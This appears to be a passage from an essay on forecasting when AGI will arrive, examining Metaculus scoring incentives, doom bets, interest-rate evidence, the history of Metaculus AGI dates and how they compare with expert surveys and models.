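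A question on whether AGI will arrive by 2040 has the same structure, because it can resolve Yes in any year but can resolve No only at the deadline. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 30% and cares half as much about a score that arrives in 2040 as about one that arrives sooner. Under the Brier score, they do best by answering 46%. On a question that asks for a date, the same impatience would favour early dates. Probably few Metaculus users think about their scores this way, but those who do will make the crowd's AGI date too early. Judging by the record on AI capabilities, however, such dates tend to be too late.

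Private bettors don't lose investment returns while they wait if neither side has to hand over money in advance. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, they break even if the probability of such growth is 20%. But the winnings may matter less to them if the economy is growing that fast, so they should want a higher probability before betting.

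### Bets that nobody can collect

Human extinction is the extreme case. A Yes share pays out only if nobody is left to collect the money, so it is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end, even if extinction is likely. A No share pays out in every future where traders survive. The Yes price should therefore fall close to zero whatever people believe. If it stops at 2% or 3%, the reason may be that the small profit from buying No at 97 or 98 cents isn't worth the wait.

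AGI questions have a milder version of this problem. Suppose traders think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and that if it does, there is a 50% chance they will be either dead or so rich that the payout won't matter. Before discounting, a Yes share is worth 25 cents to them and a No share 50 cents. The two are equally good bets when Yes trades at about 33 cents, which implies a 33% chance of AGI, well below the 50% the traders believe.

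One remedy is for the optimist to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects it to destroy humanity. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

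Both sides can gain from this bet, but its terms don't imply a single probability of doom. Doubling $100 in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan considers it mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. If Caplan could earn 2% above inflation elsewhere, the bet is fair at a 35% chance of doom. If Caplan could earn 5%, it is fair at about a 6% chance. Yudkowsky would have done better with an ordinary loan at any real rate below 5.5%, whatever the risk from AI. Yudkowsky also hoped that Caplan's record of winning bets would help the world survive, and asked Caplan to mention this motive when announcing the bet.

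In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted a similar bet with the same deadline. He received $250 up front and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) notes that the money now doubles in less than four years. If the money could earn 5% elsewhere, the bet is fair at about a 40% chance of doom. The stakes are small, perhaps because the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay. Pessimists who set the money aside as security can't spend it before the end, so the bet loses its appeal for them.

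Caplan adds that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that none seem to. This is a little unfair, since someone who puts the risk at 40% still has a 60% chance of having to repay the debt. But some economists have applied similar reasoning to whole economies. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect it to make them rich. If either belief were common, saving would fall, borrowing would rise, and real interest rates would go up. A standard approximation is

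r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is expected growth in consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise it to 8%.

If long-term real rates are only a few per cent, investors as a whole don't seem to expect either outcome soon. Bond investors have far more money at stake than anyone on a forecasting platform, which strengthens the argument. But they may not have thought about AGI, and rates also move with government borrowing and investment booms. An investor who expects AGI can profit by betting on higher rates only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Low rates are therefore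 reasonable evidence that investors don't widely expect AGI soon, but much weaker evidence about whether they are right.

Reciprocal scoring is another way to avoid the wait. Organizers score each forecaster on how closely they predict the answers of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If that group is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its answers should be to look for the truth too. Scores are available as soon as both groups have answered, even for questions about extinction. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used this method for questions it couldn't settle in time.

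The weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement. A forecaster in that tournament who correctly expected AI to win Olympiad gold by 2025 would have scored better by predicting the superforecasters' 2.3%. It may encourage careful work where the groups have good judgement, but it can't correct an error that both groups share.

Unpaid forecasters on Metaculus have no winnings to collect, but their forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if people survive. Someone who cares only about points should therefore put the chance at 0%. Forecasters who give a higher number accept a slightly worse score, which is some evidence that they are sincere, but the score can't show whether their estimate is good.

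## Why the AGI date keeps moving, and how other sources compare

Metaculus has a weak and a strong AGI question, and people often quote the date for one as if it were the date for the other. In April 2022, Leong (2022) announced in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the site's forecasters now expected the first AGI in 2036. A commenter replied that this question, the weak one, only asked for a single system to do four tasks that were "already almost solved". The strong question, which requires a robot among other things, has a separate forecast history.

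### How each date has moved

| Date of reading | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | |
| 19 April 2022 | November 2032 | |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 |
| Early 2025 | | April 2030 |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | |
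| October 2025 | | May 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The first two readings of the weak question come from a comment under Leong's post. Most of the later 2022 readings come from a blogger who checked the date for amusement. In *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), the blogger recorded a date of November 2032 at about 2 p.m. on 19 April, June 2032 before 5 p.m. that day, and 30 January 2032 on the morning of 21 April. The date had moved another three years earlier by mid-June, and a little over one more year earlier by early December.

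Roughly six-sevenths of the fall in the weak AGI date, from its peak to late March 2023, came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nine days after the release, the same blogger wondered in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) whether it had changed the forecast, and concluded that if so it was "not by much". Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives both medians for 31 October, a month before the release, when the weak date had already fallen 19 years from its peak. It had fallen about three more by late March 2023, when Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, reported it as a little over two years away.

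The strong question is harder to split up this way. A plot under Leong's second post shows its date drifting later throughout 2021 and dropping in 2022, but there is no reliable figure for the peak. Between the end of October 2022 and March 2023, the date moved from 2040 to about 2033, a period that includes the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of that seven-year shift may be noise. One commenter on the plot saw a single steep drop in early 2022 and little trend afterwards.

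The forecast date for weak AGI has moved later since 2023. The mid-2025 copy of Anthony's question has a median of May 2027, and the latest copy has a median of September 2027. In March 2023, the crowd gave even odds that a qualifying system would be public by about mid-2025. More than a year after that date, nobody had established that one was. The 2023 forecast looks too early, unlike most of the crowd's forecasts about AI abilities, but the delay may be due more to the question's Atari game requirement than to slow progress in AI.

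The strong date has moved both later and earlier. Metaculus's page showed April 2030 in early 2025, and by October the date had moved three years further into the future. It was September 2032 when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored the page in March 2026, and within months it had moved almost two years earlier.

Extrapolating these movements works badly. The commenter who made the plot in 2023 fitted a straight line to the strong question's history and found that the predicted date was getting 5.5 years earlier each year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would match the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards gave 31 October 2023.

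### Learning from AI systems, or from each other

The most natural explanation for the 2022 fall is that AI got better. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Scott Alexander linked the April drop to three announcements: DALL-E 2, which draws pictures from descriptions; PaLM, a large language model from Google; and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model and paper suggesting that labs could get better results from the same computing power. In May, DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network that could hold a conversation, play Atari games and control a robot arm.

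Gato mattered to the weak question mainly because it combined language and game-playing in a "single system", as the criteria require, rather than because it was impressive. David Johnston, who was forecasting on the question, explained in a comment on Jotto999's (2022) *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that this had seemed like something no lab would bother to do, so the question might stay open long after AI could do each task separately. After Gato, Johnston's forecast moved from 2034 to 2026. A careful forecaster should update this way when a question has odd criteria. But Johnston added, "I also tend to defer somewhat to the community", and the community was also moving toward an earlier date.

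Gato also came too late to explain most of the fall. The weak AGI date had already reached January 2032 by 21 April, about three weeks before DeepMind announced Gato.

Alexander found the April drop strange. The crowd had halved its estimate of the time remaining, from about 20 years to about 10, over announcements that didn't seem more important than four or five others in the previous decade. He offered a second explanation, a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky had published early that month on LessWrong, which many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read. The post said AI would probably kill everyone fairly soon. It contained little new about dates, but it frightened people. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them have, but wrote that he didn't know whether that sort of thing moves forecasts.

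The number of forecasters on the weak question had also jumped, from 284 to 354 in a month, according to another commenter on Leong's first post. The commenter asked whether the old forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with earlier dates had arrived. The second explanation is a serious possibility because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. If the 70 newcomers had also made the 70 latest forecasts, the e^√n formula would have given them about seven-eighths of the total weight, and the median could have fallen by years even if no existing forecaster had changed their mind. Some existing forecasters certainly updated too, so the real effect was smaller.

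The rise in 2021 is at least as puzzling as the fall. The researcher and essayist Gwern Branwen, commenting on the strong question's plot, recalled 2021 as a year full of results showing that larger models work better, which should have brought the date forward. One suggested explanation for the weak question is that forecasters had expected GPT-4 and grew less confident when it didn't appear. The weak date moved 15 years later and then came back. If it had stayed at its 2020 level of 2032, the developments of 2022 would have brought it forward about four years, which seems a reasonable response to them.

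Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in May 2022. He argued that forecasters should have updated their forecasts sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published over the previous few years. Johnston's reasoning partly answers this, because a forecaster could have known about every component without knowing that anyone would combine them. It doesn't answer the complaint for the strong question, whose other requirements Gato was far from meeting.

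Jotto999 wrote the post because Yudkowsky had treated the crowd's moves as a point in his favour. It compares him to a financial pundit who always predicts trouble and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argues that forecasters who want credit should publish clear predictions in advance, with probabilities attached, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Kokotajlo thought the post exaggerated what Yudkowsky had claimed, but agreed that Yudkowsky had barely any track record. The same standard applies to the Metaculus crowd, which Jotto999 was defending. In 2022 the crowd had no long-range record on AGI dates either, and a shift in its median towards someone's opinion doesn't prove that opinion right.

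### How much movement is too much?

A good probability forecast changes only when the forecaster learns something they couldn't have predicted, so nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. A forecaster who expects to lower their probability next month should lower it today.

It also limits how much a forecast should move in total. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows this for yes-or-no questions. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a forecaster who handles evidence correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. From a first forecast of p until the question settles, that is p(1 − p).

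Suppose the forecast for an invented question, "Will AI pass a certain test by 2030?", starts at 0.3. The expected total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the forecast then moves to 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and finally to 0 when the question resolves No, the squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.01. They add up to 0.51, more than twice the expected amount.

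That suggests overreaction but doesn't prove it, because 0.21 is an average over many questions and any one of them can exceed it. A forecaster who stays at 0.3 until the answer arrives will see a movement of 0.49 if it is Yes and 0.09 if it is No. If Yes happens 30% of the time, the average is 0.21, so a score of 0.49 on one question doesn't mean the forecaster made a mistake. The simplest test for ruling out good forecasting on a single question, with 95% confidence, requires a total above 4.2, which would take 47 swings of 30 percentage points each. Augenblick and Rabin derive somewhat lower limits, but the forecast on a single question would still have to swing wildly to exceed them.

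The AGI questions are even harder to test because they ask for a date. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, which gives a natural scale for judging whether a change is large, but dates have no such scale. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however jumpy, could be quite normal for a rational forecaster facing some pattern of news. A median can even drift predictably without the forecaster making a mistake. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely at any moment in the next ten years has a median five years away. If a year passes without AGI, nine years remain and the median is 4.5 years away, which is six months later on the calendar.

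In early 2025, the crowd forecast on the strong question put a quarter of its probability before 10 October 2026. If forecasters had since learned only that AGI hadn't arrived, they would have removed that quarter, and the median of the remaining probability would have moved to around 2033. The actual median was November 2030, almost unchanged since early 2025. Forecasters therefore seem to have responded to AI progress by setting the date about two years earlier than they would have based on the passage of time alone. This estimate is rough, partly because the question can resolve to a past date if someone later recognises that a system qualified.

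Tests on large sets of questions find that people revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin examined forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. After removing very short-term changes, they found almost no excess movement in sports prices on the betting exchange Betfair. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) finds that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If Metaculus forecasters do the same, they could easily overreact to each product announcement and still adjust too slowly to the overall trend.

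Running the same test on Metaculus's resolved yes-or-no questions about AI would be more informative than further argument about April 2022. It would need to be paired with a test for herding, which can have the opposite effect and keep the median moving slowly in the same direction for days or weeks. The weak date slid steadily between 19 and 21 April, well after the announcements, which could reflect either herding or independent forecasters logging in on different days.

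### What other sources expect

Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on short-range questions, published AGI forecasts in 2022 and again in 2023 (Samotsvety, 2023). AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, modeled when AI companies could afford enough computing power. The newest dates are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Each source defines the milestone differently.

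| Source | What has to happen | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | A system can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for knowledge, who can consult experts | 2041 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
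| Cotra, 2022 | Software changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 2040 |
| Panel experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that a system on sale outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

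The two rows for AI researchers come from the same survey but differ by about 70 years. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The way researchers are asked for probabilities also matters. Those asked for the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task put it about 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for the probability by fixed years implied 34 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that optimists about AI may be overrepresented in such surveys, though Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates.

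Researchers' dates also shift a lot. Their 50% date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in summer 2022 and 2047 in October 2023. Between the last two surveys, the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 more researchers in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with "sooner than we thought" in the subtitle. The answers, which include the estimate of about 2054 for a Millennium Problem, were nearly two years old when published.

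The Samotsvety team quickly raised its odds of AGI by the early 2040s. In 2022 it gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. In January 2023, eight participants each gave the year by which they thought AGI was 50% likely. Their answers averaged 2041 and ranged from 2034 to 2060. They attributed the change to spending more time thinking about the question and using the latest systems. They also warned that their track record came mostly from questions settled within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

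Cotra's model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution. It then projects when somebody could pay for it, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets. In 2020 her median was 2050, and two years later she revised it to 2040. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Hadshar reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the same model with superforecasters' estimates for some of the inputs, the median was about 2080.

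The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, models a nearer milestone, an "automated coder" that a leading AI company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. One version of the model starts from how much AI speeds up coding now. In mid-2026 Kokotajlo estimated the speedup at 2 times and the speedup needed for the milestone at 20 times. He assumed that the gain, meaning the speedup minus 1, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which points to the first half of 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, it would take three and a half years. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied much faster doubling, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to other researchers. The project also assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible. Metaculus forecasters have to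 allow for delays, and voters on the strong question's page ranked a Chinese war with Taiwan as the most important factor, ahead of strong US regulation.

The panel's median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, need adjusting before they are compared with Metaculus because they assume AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by the experts' 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives roughly 40%, so their unconditional median would be in the later 2050s. Panelists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, before most of the year's advances in mathematics.

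### Whether the platforms add anything new

Definitions explain some of the gap between the panel and Metaculus, but who answers also matters a great deal. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about a system that, according to Hadshar, had to meet harder criteria than in Metaculus's weak question and easier criteria than in its strong question. The tournament's superforecasters gave 2060. On the day their forecasts closed, Metaculus had 2028 for the weak question and 2040 for the strong one. Differences in wording can't explain why the superforecasters gave a date 20 years later than the strong question's for a system with easier criteria. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose these.

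The platforms also share sources with other forecasters. Samotsvety based its definition on a Metaculus question. Teams in the tournament cited Cotra's report, and some justified earlier dates by pointing out that other forecasts had recently moved earlier. Eli Lifland contributed to Samotsvety's forecasts and is also one of the AI Futures modellers. If a Metaculus user reads Cotra's report, a tournament team reads Metaculus, and both then move their dates earlier, the two changes are weaker evidence than two independent changes would be.

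If n forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is c, their average is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c) independent forecasts. Five sources with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI dates, but 0.6 seems plausible for people who read the same few reports and watch the same product launches.

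The timing of the 2022 fall is the best evidence that Metaculus forecasters do more than repeat other people's forecasts. By 19 June, the weak date had dropped 18 years from its peak, and the strong date was falling too. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers that summer, their date for machines that can do every task had barely moved since 2016. It fell 13 years by autumn 2023. Cotra published her revision in August 2022. Both changes came after the Metaculus drop, so its forecasters can't have copied them.
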